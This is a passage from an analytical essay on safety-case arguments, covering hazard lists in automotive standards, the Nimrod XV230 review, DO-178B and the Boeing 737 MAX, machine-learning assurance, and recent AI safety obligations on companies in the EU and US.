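Automatic emergency braking, for example, stops a car if the driver does not react to an obstacle. Engineers following ISO 26262 ask how it could malfunction. The car might brake hard when the road is clear, or fail to brake when it should. They consider each malfunction in different driving situations and rate three things: the severity of injury (up to 3), exposure to the situation (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from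 A to D, with D the most demanding. A malfunction with the highest rating on all three scales gets level D, and lowering any one rating by a step reduces it to C. They then set a safety goal for each hazard and argue that the design achieves it through measures such as fault detection and backup components.

Suppose a pale lorry is crossing the road against a bright sky. The camera records the scene correctly. The software runs without error but classifies the side of the lorry as sky, so the car does not brake. The hazard log may well contain "fails to brake for an obstacle", supported by excellent evidence that no electrical fault or programming error will cause it. But if the argument covers only ways the system could depart from its specification, it omits this cause, because the system met its specification and still misread the scene.

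The usual remedies do not help much either. A second camera of the same kind protects against a broken lens, but it would probably mistake the lorry for sky too.

Whether the lorry counts as an omission depends on the wording of the top-level claim, as with the nurse's typing error on the infusion pump. The lorry is an omission if the manufacturer claims that the braking system is safe, but not if the claim covers only malfunctions.

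ISO dealt with this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It came out as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers harm caused by an intended function that is not good enough for the situation, and harm from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too heavily on a driver assistance system.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting where it can operate. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis and extensive testing, and each one they find becomes a known scenario. The argument therefore has an explicit place for dangers that nobody has listed, much like the branch for "all other problems" in the car experiments.

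Testing can also put a rough limit on the size of that group. Suppose that new hazardous scenarios turn up at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without meeting one is:

e^(−rn)

If hazardous surprises occur independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in n kilometres falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After a million kilometres without a surprise, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 per million kilometres. But if 100,000 customers each drive 10,000 kilometres a year, they cover a billion kilometres, and a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 hazardous surprises a year. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the customers' roads and that testers recognize hazardous scenarios when they meet them.

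### What a written list allows a reader to check

Despite these gaps, a hazard list has an important advantage over a general assurance that the developer was careful. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) describes completeness as a necessity and says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. A published list lets outsiders check this too. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team found 18 causes of trouble in the gas piping and the second method found 46, so a reviewer comparing the lists would know to look there first. A statement that the team had followed an accepted procedure would not have directed the reviewer to the gas piping.

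This defence works best for a reader who has something to compare the list with. In the fault tree experiments, most people shown a shortened list failed to allow for what was missing, even with a branch to remind them. A reviewer with accident records or another team's analysis can compare entries one by one and relies less on memory to notice gaps. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and data sources for this reason, and Suokas and Pyy recommend that plants systematically collect operating experience to add to the analysis done during design.

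Comparing lists will not reveal a hazard that the authors included but misjudged, as happened with hazard H73 in the Nimrod safety case.

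## The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. Entry H73 in its hazard log covered a catastrophic fire at one of its hot-air ducts, and the Ministry of Defence rated this hazard "Tolerable". On 2 September 2006, a fire that started at that duct destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 service personnel on board.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to examine the aircraft's safety case as part of a wider inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The engineers had found and recorded this hazard, which counts against the view that safety cases fail mainly because their structure hides risks.

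### The loss of XV230

XV230 was the first Nimrod to join the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On its last flight, a fire broke out in the bomb bay just after the aircraft had refuelled in the air. The aircraft exploded before the crew could land at Kandahar, according to the accident summary *NIM, vicinity Kandahar Afghanistan, 2006*. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew could not reach the fire.

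The heat came from the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down in flight and restart them. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, gave the temperature of the pipes as 400 degrees. The duct ran through the bottom of a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, close to fuel pipes, according to an account from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Any fuel that escaped into the bay would tend to collect around the duct.

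The source of the fuel is less certain. Investigators had to leave the crash site early because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, ranks an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source, followed by a leak from a fuel coupling in the bay. It rates a failure of the hot duct that damaged a coupling as much less likely. The Review rejects the coroner's different conclusion about the fuel, but states with certainty that the duct ignited it.

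Three design changes over 20 years made the fire possible. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling pack that drew hot air from the duct, so the duct stayed hot for longer. In about 1989, British Aerospace permanently fitted the air-to-air refuelling equipment. If the fuel did overflow during refuelling, the fire could not have happened without both the duct and the refuelling equipment. An engineer who checked only the last change could easily have missed the combination.

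### Three organisations and three phases

New regulations in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out Phases 1 and 2. Its engineers divided the aircraft into zones, looked for hazards in each zone, entered them in the hazard log and began to assess them. In Phase 3, the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team settled the outstanding hazards. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In principle, the manufacturer, the customer and an outsider would all look at each hazard.

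The Review found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Open hazards still needed work, and many had only a vague recommendation for more of it. Unclassified hazards had no risk category. A hazard could be both, as H73 was, so between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards were unfinished.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the customer's project team and the adviser, QinetiQ, the impression that it had completed the task. The Review concluded that the company "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards were unfinished. Both organisations could have found this out from the company's reports, but the project team did not read them carefully and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team had also put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and had not properly appointed an independent safety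 adviser to audit it.

When the Review came out, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologized, and the Ministry of Defence did the same for its own mistakes.

### How H73 became tolerable

A fire that could bring down an aircraft has the worst possible severity, so H73 could be tolerable only if the fire was very unlikely.

Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the assessment had graded a dry-bay explosion as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, according to Army Technology. A BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. The Review gives a slightly different sequence, in which BAE Systems handed over H73 without a classification and the project team later categorized it as "Tolerable" on an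 "inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". The accounts leave some doubt about who first judged the fire improbable, but the project team was responsible for the final rating.

The ministry had little basis for such a low estimate. To work out how often such a fire would occur, an engineer needs to know how often fuel gets near the duct, how often the duct fails, and how likely the fuel is to ignite. Chapter 13 of the Review, which the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA reproduces, criticizes management between 1998 and 2006 for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks and not analysing past duct failures. If leaks were ten times as common as the assessors believed, fires from leaks would be too, and nobody was collecting the figures needed to correct the estimate.

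In November 2004, a hot-air duct serving the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call". About four months of work on the safety case remained, so there was time to look at H73 again.

In the inequality for total risk, H73 was one of the listed risks, r1 to rn, not part of r0, the risk through no listed branch. A reviewer who checked only whether the hazard list was complete would have found H73 on it and looked no further. The reviewer also needed to check whether any evidence supported its rating.

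### Why nobody examined a hazard on the list

There are four common explanations, and the Review gives direct support to three of them.

**Careless work.** The safety case was clearly careless. The Review calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and describes errors of fact, analysis and risk categorization throughout. But carelessness should lead to some hazards being rated too high and others too low. A single hazard, H73, cannot show whether the mistakes were mostly in one direction, as the next explanation implies they would be.

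The Review found a widespread assumption that Nimrods must be safe because they had flown successfully for 30 years. It says this assumption "fatally undermined" the work on the safety case and turned it into a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's description of the result as "archaeological".

The same assumption could be built into a safety case's design. The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004), for a different RAF aircraft, was meant to record the "implicit safety case" that the ministry deemed to exist on 29 April 2003. Only later changes needed their own explicit safety cases. This does not mean that anyone neglected a hazard on the Tornado, but a Nimrod safety case built the same way would have accepted the duct, the cooling pack and the refuelling equipment from the start, because all three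 were already in place.

Thirty years without such a fire is also weaker evidence than it sounds. By the formula used earlier for test driving, an engineer who has seen no fire in T years can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/T a year. Thirty years without a fire is therefore consistent with a rate of one every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, and 12 years without a fire is consistent with a rate of one every four years. These calculations also assume that the aircraft kept flying in the same way, but the RAF used its Nimrods heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

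**Dividing the analysis into zones** should have brought the fuel and the heat together. The explanation that they were in separate parts of the analysis, so nobody connected them, would be a good criticism of an analysis divided by system, with one branch for fuel and another for hot air. According to the ministry's own guidance, ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, the zonal method examines hazards that result from where a system is located. AAPWG, a working group on ageing aircraft, defines a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction between systems. The duct and the fuel couplings were in the same bay, and hazard H73 did get onto the list.

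The criticism fits the refuelling overflow better. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought fuel might have overflowed from the No. 1 tank and accumulated in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. An engineer studying the dry bay would look for leaks from the pipes and couplings inside it. An overflow starts outside the bay, happens only during refuelling, and does not require anything in the bay to break. The Review's executive summary gives a number for the duct hazard, H73, but none for the overflow. It also says that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and that careful work would have identified the risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment. So the list may have been incomplete even though it included H73. The summary does not blame the zones for this, so that explanation is an inference.

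The Review strongly supports the explanation that a summary hid the unfinished entries, so the project team and QinetiQ thought the work was finished and accepted it at the handover in 2004. This does not explain why the project team rated H73 "Tolerable" in the third phase. By then it was going through the outstanding hazards one at a time, so it must have known that they were outstanding.

The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway explains the most, including why BAE Systems left so much unfinished, why the project team did not read the reports carefully and QinetiQ did not read them at all, and why a hazard got a reassuring grade on so little evidence. Financial pressure in the ministry probably strengthened that belief, because a team short of time and money has an extra reason to think the aircraft is fine. From 2000, the organisation that supported RAF aircraft was trying to cut its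 costs by 20 per cent in five years, and the Review found that financial targets had displaced safety as the priority.

The structure of the safety case played a smaller part. The project team could settle H73 by giving it a category, and "Tolerable" looks the same in a table whether it rests on extensive leak data or none. If the log had shown the evidence for each rating beside the rating, the gap for H73 would have been easier to see, though someone would still have had to look.

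### Whether another structure would have done better

A process-based argument would have had to show that the aircraft met the design standards for its type. Another post in the same forum thread argues that it did not, because the layout of the fuel and hot-air systems never complied with AvP 970, a British military design standard. The post adds that some records of how the ministry and the manufacturer cleared the original design are missing. A forum post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, checking the layout against the standard could have exposed the problem without an estimate of how often fuel would leak. Thirty years of successful flying would not have shown that the aircraft met the standard.

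But a process-based argument is only as reliable as the people following the process. The project team did not follow its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ signed off the work in breach of the relevant regulations and standards. An honest process-based argument would have had to include both failures, but people who were treating the safety case as a "tickbox" exercise would probably have recorded that the process had been followed.

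A property-based argument might have included the claim that no fuel could reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. Anyone who checked this claim against the dry bay could have seen that it was doubtful at best. Baber himself told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". The claim covers an overflow, a leaking coupling and any other source of fuel, so the people making it would not have needed to know which was most likely. They would have had to shield the duct, stop refuelling in the air or admit that the claim was false. After the accident, the RAF did stop refuelling its Nimrods in the air.

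This is the most promising alternative, but it benefits from hindsight. Somebody has to think of the right property, and the easiest way to find this one is to start from the hazard that fuel might meet a hot duct. Authors under pressure could also have weakened the claim to "fuel is unlikely to reach the duct", which would have brought back the same unsupported estimate. A property-based argument would have helped mainly by making it harder to accept H73 without changing the aircraft.

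### The "Risk Case" and its critics

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring its safety cases in-house and call them "Risk Cases". *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, explains that the new name was meant to remind people that the document is for managing risk, not assuming safety. The article defines a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels" (as low as reasonably practicable). A Risk Case should also be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

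Most of this responds to what went wrong. The Review says that the project team "outsourced its thinking", and people who write their own safety case have to do at least some of the thinking themselves. A shorter, clearer document is also more likely to be read than the reports QinetiQ never opened.

A short safety case can also leave out risks, however. In 2004, the long reports contained the unfinished entries, and the handover meetings gave the misleading impression. A succinct Risk Case would have helped only if it had stated prominently that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open. Like other hazard-based arguments, a Risk Case can also cover only the risks that its authors identified, and the refuelling overflow may not have been among them.

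Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations. (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* counts 90.) The largest change was a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which began work on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. The new name was less successful, as the Ministry of Defence's *MASSC*, a later manual for military aircraft, still uses "safety case".

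The manual also departs from the Review in substance. It says that hazard management was the "overwhelming focus" of Haddon-Cave's recommendations, and adds to it compliance with safety regulations and confidence in the processes that produce the evidence. The ministry therefore ended up combining hazard-based and process-based argument. In the manual's worked example, the assumption that engineers have identified all credible hazards needs its own justification elsewhere in the safety case.

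The manual gives air-to-air refuelling as an example of an activity that can be overlooked in a single argument for the whole aircraft. It suggests that such activities may need a separate module, and requires the safety case to address them explicitly either way. It also says that authors should define how and where crews will use the aircraft, so that a new use clearly falls outside the existing argument and prompts a reassessment. If British Aerospace had worked under that rule in 1989, someone would have had to ask how the new refuelling equipment affected the safety of an aircraft that already had a hot duct in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay.

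Other critics dispute the Review's account of when the failures began. The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that Haddon-Cave dated them from 1998, the year of a major defence review, and left out earlier audits and other evidence. The inquiry's terms of reference went back to 1979. The Review did trace the design flaws to 1969, so the dispute is mainly about when the ministry's safety management went wrong. If it was already failing before the cuts, restoring money and staff would not have been enough to get H73 assessed properly.

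## Arguments organised by process and compliance

After the loss of the Nimrod, the Ministry of Defence required its safety cases to also show compliance and sound processes. In civil aviation, safety arguments for software already rely mostly on this kind of evidence. Under the industry's standard, DO-178B (published in 1992 and revised as DO-178C in 2011), a manufacturer can win approval by showing how it developed the software, without estimating how often the software will fail.

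### From a standard to a conclusion

The argument runs through six steps:

1. Engineers judge how serious the consequences would be if a function failed.
2. That judgment fixes an integrity level, which DO-178B calls a software level.
3. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives apply, and how many of them someone other than the developer must check.
4. The developers do the work and keep records, such as plans, reviews and test results.
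5. An assessor compares the records with the objectives.
6. The assessor concludes that the software is safe enough for that function.

DO-178B sets these numbers of objectives. The last column gives the failure rate that aviation regulators usually tolerate for an effect of that severity.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Independent checks | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 | 1 in a billion hours |
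| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No limit |

Regulators accept this kind of argument because testing cannot demonstrate the rates in the last column. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing software to the Level A rate would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours. Even a test that long would leave a lot of doubt, because by the formula used earlier for test driving, software that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through without a failure.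 Software somewhat worse than the target could therefore easily pass.

Even industries that rely on safety cases use standards for this reason. British nuclear operators write safety cases against high-level goals, but *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* points out that the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards wherever a system's reliability depends heavily on software.

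### The weak link

The doubtful step is the last one, from "the developers met the objectives" to "the software is safe enough". It needs a separate justification that meeting these objectives removes the faults that matter in this product.

According to Habli and colleagues, DO-178B states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that engineers cannot use the levels in a safety assessment as they use hardware failure rates. Under the standard, an assessor therefore cannot take "Level A" to mean one failure in a billion hours.

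The table gives another reason for doubt, because the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 10,000 between Level C and Level A, while the developers take on nine more objectives and 23 more independent checks. The extra work may well improve the software, but nothing in the standard shows that it makes the software 10,000 times more reliable. Habli and colleagues quote Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes required at each level of IEC 61508 came from value judgments. They also quote John McDermid's tentative view that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates.

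The airline safety record is some evidence that the standards work. Over one five-year period, the worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, which would be hard to achieve with bad software. But airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and regular maintenance, so the record cannot show how much the software objectives contributed.

### The York comparison

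Habli and colleagues propose keeping the process evidence and adding an explicit argument about the product. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013) worked out how a developer would justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, first with an assurance case and then by following DO-178B. McDermid wrote the paper with three of the York researchers behind the proposal and its forerunners.

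The assurance case started from ways the software could contribute to a hazard, such as failing to apply the brakes, and showed why each piece of evidence gave reason to believe it would not do so. A reader who disagreed could point to the step that seemed wrong.

DO-178B sets objectives for planning, requirements, coding, testing and change control, so an assessor can see whether the developers skipped something. The committee that wrote the standard had reasons for choosing those objectives, but a developer does not have to restate those reasons or show that they apply to a particular braking system. If the brakes work in a way the committee did not foresee, its reasons may not apply, even if the records are complete.

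Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that an explicit argument is useful even to a developer who follows a prescriptive standard. The researchers, who had helped to develop assurance cases, used one system as a worked example. They compared what a reader can see under each approach, but did not establish which would lead to fewer accidents.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX won approval

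In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737-8 MAX as a modified version of the existing 737 Next Generation. Parts of the design still relied on the original 737's certification in 1967. Two of the new aircraft later crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the flight controls. The FAA requested the review from experts on its own staff, at NASA and at nine aviation authorities from other countries or regions. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines Boeing's safety assessment.

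Both concentrate on a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the air. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

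### A function assessed in pieces

The rule for modified aircraft requires manufacturers to assess each change and the areas that the change affects. MCAS was a change. The sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment, even though a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the rule to areas that affect a change.

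Boeing's description of what MCAS did and which signals it used was also scattered across several certification documents. Many of the certification documents were revised versions of those for the older aircraft. Different groups at the FAA heard about different parts of the system. The review team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have asked for a separate paper on this new use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

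Boeing analysed one worst case for sensor failures, in which the aircraft lost one sensor and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single false reading had seemed less serious, and Boeing did not analyse it separately. MCAS made that failure far more dangerous, and one sensor is more likely to fail than two.

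Meanwhile the design kept changing. Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. The formal safety assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, but the low-speed values were added in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator after deciding on the low-speed extension, and left the ratings unchanged. But the review team found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

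### How the rating set the standard of proof

Boeing had identified the hazard that MCAS might activate when it should not, but as with the Nimrod's H73, the problem was the rating. Boeing classed the hazard as "major" for normal flight, which imposed much weaker design requirements than "catastrophic" would have. A higher rating would also have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

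The rating depended on how pilots would respond. To test this, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a false reading, such as the vibrating control column that warns of a stall and the alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

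Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the Lion Air flight, the first movement lasted 10 seconds, and over 20 more followed within about six minutes. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

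Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight switched off the electric controls for the stabilizer and landed safely. Their success shows that the response was possible, but a safety assessment must estimate how often crews will manage it. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the investigation had found "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what these crews experienced.

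A wrong rating is especially harmful to an argument based on process because the rating comes first and determines which objectives developers must meet. Developers can meet every objective for the wrong level, and an assessor who checks the records will find them in order.

### Compliance and overall safety

The review team wrote in its covering letter that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety", because complex systems may interact in ways that the rules do not cover. The team found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for modified aircraft. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects, how systems fit together, or how people use them. Some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them.

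However, the MAX did not meet every rule. Boeing never assessed MCAS against the regulation on equipment that pilots use. The team found many ways in which Boeing's development process fell short of the industry guidance it had agreed to follow. Boeing's own instructions for safe design were to try removing a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it, but for MCAS the company relied on the pilots. One required test examined how the aircraft handled after three seconds of unwanted stabilizer movement. Boeing used a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, giving 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could have moved the stabilizer 0.8 degrees in the same time.

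The single sensor is the best evidence against relying on compliance, because the rule did not cover it. Most of the other failures are evidence that people did not follow good rules closely enough. Both reviews used preliminary accident reports, but the FAA's later review of the redesigned aircraft supports their focus, listing the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues (FAA, 2021).

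### What process evidence can reveal

The reviewers found many of these problems by studying the process. For example, the records showed that the safety assessment had stopped at Revision C. A flight test of the finished aircraft would not have revealed this, because the software would have behaved the same whether or not the assessment covered later revisions.

Records can also show that a test result is unreliable. The review team noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual stabilizer wheel. A pilot who turned the wheel easily in that simulator might have struggled in the air, where the force grows with speed and with the distance the stabilizer has moved. Habli and colleagues think process evidence is mainly useful for judging whether such results can be trusted. A rigorous process does not guarantee safe software, but it gives an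 assessor more reason to trust the test results and proofs it produces.

Process evidence can also expose a weak organisation. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that did this, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The review team reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees and found that internal procedures made it harder for them to talk to the FAA directly. All this is a good reason to check the approvals again, though it doesn't prove that any particular part of the aircraft was unsafe.

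These examples suggest that a breach of process is stronger evidence that a project is unsafe than compliance is that it is safe. Suppose that half of all projects meet their safety target, and that the required process was followed in 90 per cent of those projects and in 60 per cent of the projects that missed the target. Out of 100 projects, 75 followed the process and 45 of these met the target, so learning that a project complied raises the chance that it is safe from 50 to 60 per cent. Of the 25 that did not comply, only five met the target, so learning of a breach lowers the chance to 20 per cent. The figures are invented, but the same pattern appears whenever most developers comply, including most of those whose products are unsafe.

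Process records are a good source of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. A safety case that omits these records gives reviewers fewer ways to discover that a reassuring result is wrong. External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case objected to this kind of omission.

### AMLAS and machine learning

Standards like DO-178B fit machine learning poorly, because they require developers to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. At York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) wrote a method for machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers keep records and fill in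 a GSN template to argue what those records establish. The process therefore produces an explicit argument, much as the York comparison recommended.

At the data stage, for example, the method requires developers to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For software that detects pedestrians, this should lead them to ask whether the data include wheelchair users, children and people walking at night. They must also keep the final test data away from the team that trains the model, so that nobody can tune the model to the test.

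Like the York template for software safety arguments, AMLAS relies on a wider analysis to find the hazards of the whole vehicle. It also assumes that the component has a definite job. Developers can say what complete data would mean for a pedestrian detector on certain roads, but this is much harder for a general-purpose model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs.

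### Duties on AI companies

The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to write a framework for managing severe, large-scale risks. They must assess those risks before releasing a model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. They must also assign responsibility for the risks to named parts of the company and report serious incidents.

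The code also lists four risks that every company signing it must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also search for other large-scale risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and it decides which of the risks it finds belong in this second group. If its staff respond like the people in the fault tree experiments, they will give most of their attention to the four named risks and too little to the open-ended search.

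Companies also have more say over the standard of proof than aircraft manufacturers do. In aviation, regulators decide what "catastrophic" means and how rare a catastrophic failure must be. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are unacceptable. It has to justify these choices, but two companies could examine the same danger carefully and set different limits.

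The American commitments are more recent and cover particular risks in less detail. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline.

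These deadlines require people and procedures for checking safety but do not specify which dangers to check for. The companies must hire their auditors before the deadline for the control standards, so the auditors may first have to decide what to audit. If they check only whether a company followed its own controls, they will miss any risk that the controls do not cover. Hiring an outsider is also not enough, since the Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports it had not read.

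In October, the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Because incident reports describe what an AI system actually did, they could reveal some dangers that nobody had thought to include in the companies' own lists, provided that someone recognizes the event as an incident and reports it.

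## Arguments organised by property

Records of how a company worked give only indirect evidence of how its product behaves. A property-based argument starts from the behaviour. Its writers then have to explain why safety follows from the chosen properties. The argument depends mostly on that explanation, because it does not cover any harm that is independent of those properties.

### From a property to safety

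The method has four steps.

1. The authors choose the properties. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, list accuracy, response time, availability, security and fail-safe behaviour among the candidates. The right choice depends on the system. A reactor's protection system must respond quickly, but speed has no bearing on safety in a program that calculates stresses offline. For an AI model, the property may be the absence of a capability.
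2. They define each property precisely. A fail-safe infusion pump might be one that stops when it detects a fault. That is reasonable for a painkiller, but it could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug.
3. They show that the system has the properties. They may be able to prove a limit on response time, but they usually need statistics to support a claim about reliability. For maintainability, they may have only indirect evidence, such as compliance with coding rules.
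4. They supply a theory that links the properties to safety.

Fowler, Perrin and Pierce, in *2020 Foresight*, an article on air traffic management, express this link in a notation that they adapted from the software engineer Michael Jackson:

P, S ⊢ R

R is what has to happen in the world for people to be safe, S is what the system does, and P is a set of facts about its surroundings. ⊢ means that R follows from P and S together. For the infusion pump, S might be that the flow stays within 5 per cent of the programmed rate, and R that the pump does not harm the patient. R then follows only if P includes the facts that the nurse programs the right rate, that the bag contains the right drug and that there is no air in the line.

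Laboratory tests of the flow rate support only S. If whoever writes the argument never writes down P, they may not notice that they have assumed air embolism will not occur. P can also change while the pump stays the same. If the hospital switches to a more concentrated solution, an accurate pump running at the old rate will deliver an overdose.

Bishop and colleagues use a simplified example from the nuclear industry to show where the difficulty lies. A computer has to guarantee some condition in a power plant. They divide the claim that it does so into two: the specification is adequate to guarantee the condition, and the software implements the specification correctly. They then break part of the software claim into eight smaller claims, for instance that the operating system copies sensor readings to the right place in memory. Engineers can check many such claims by analysing the code.

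The eight checks would not detect a mistake in the specification, because the developers would build it into the software. Bishop and colleagues say experience in every industrial sector shows that such mistakes are a significant cause of failure in highly reliable computer systems. Their example also leaves out timing, as they acknowledge, so all eight claims could be true of a computer that responded too slowly to protect the plant.

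### Adelard's three-part scheme

Adelard, the firm behind the CAE notation, recommends combining arguments about properties with two other kinds of argument. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) describes this approach as a triangle. One part of the case makes claims about how the system must behave, another shows compliance with accepted standards, and the third investigates known vulnerabilities.

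A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to a hazard in some circumstances, such as a program's inability to handle division by zero. Engineers who start from required behaviour work down from the top-level claim and might ask whether a pump keeps to its programmed rate. Those who start from vulnerabilities work up from the details. They might notice that the pump divides by the flow rate to calculate how long the bag will last, and ask what happens if a nurse enters zero.

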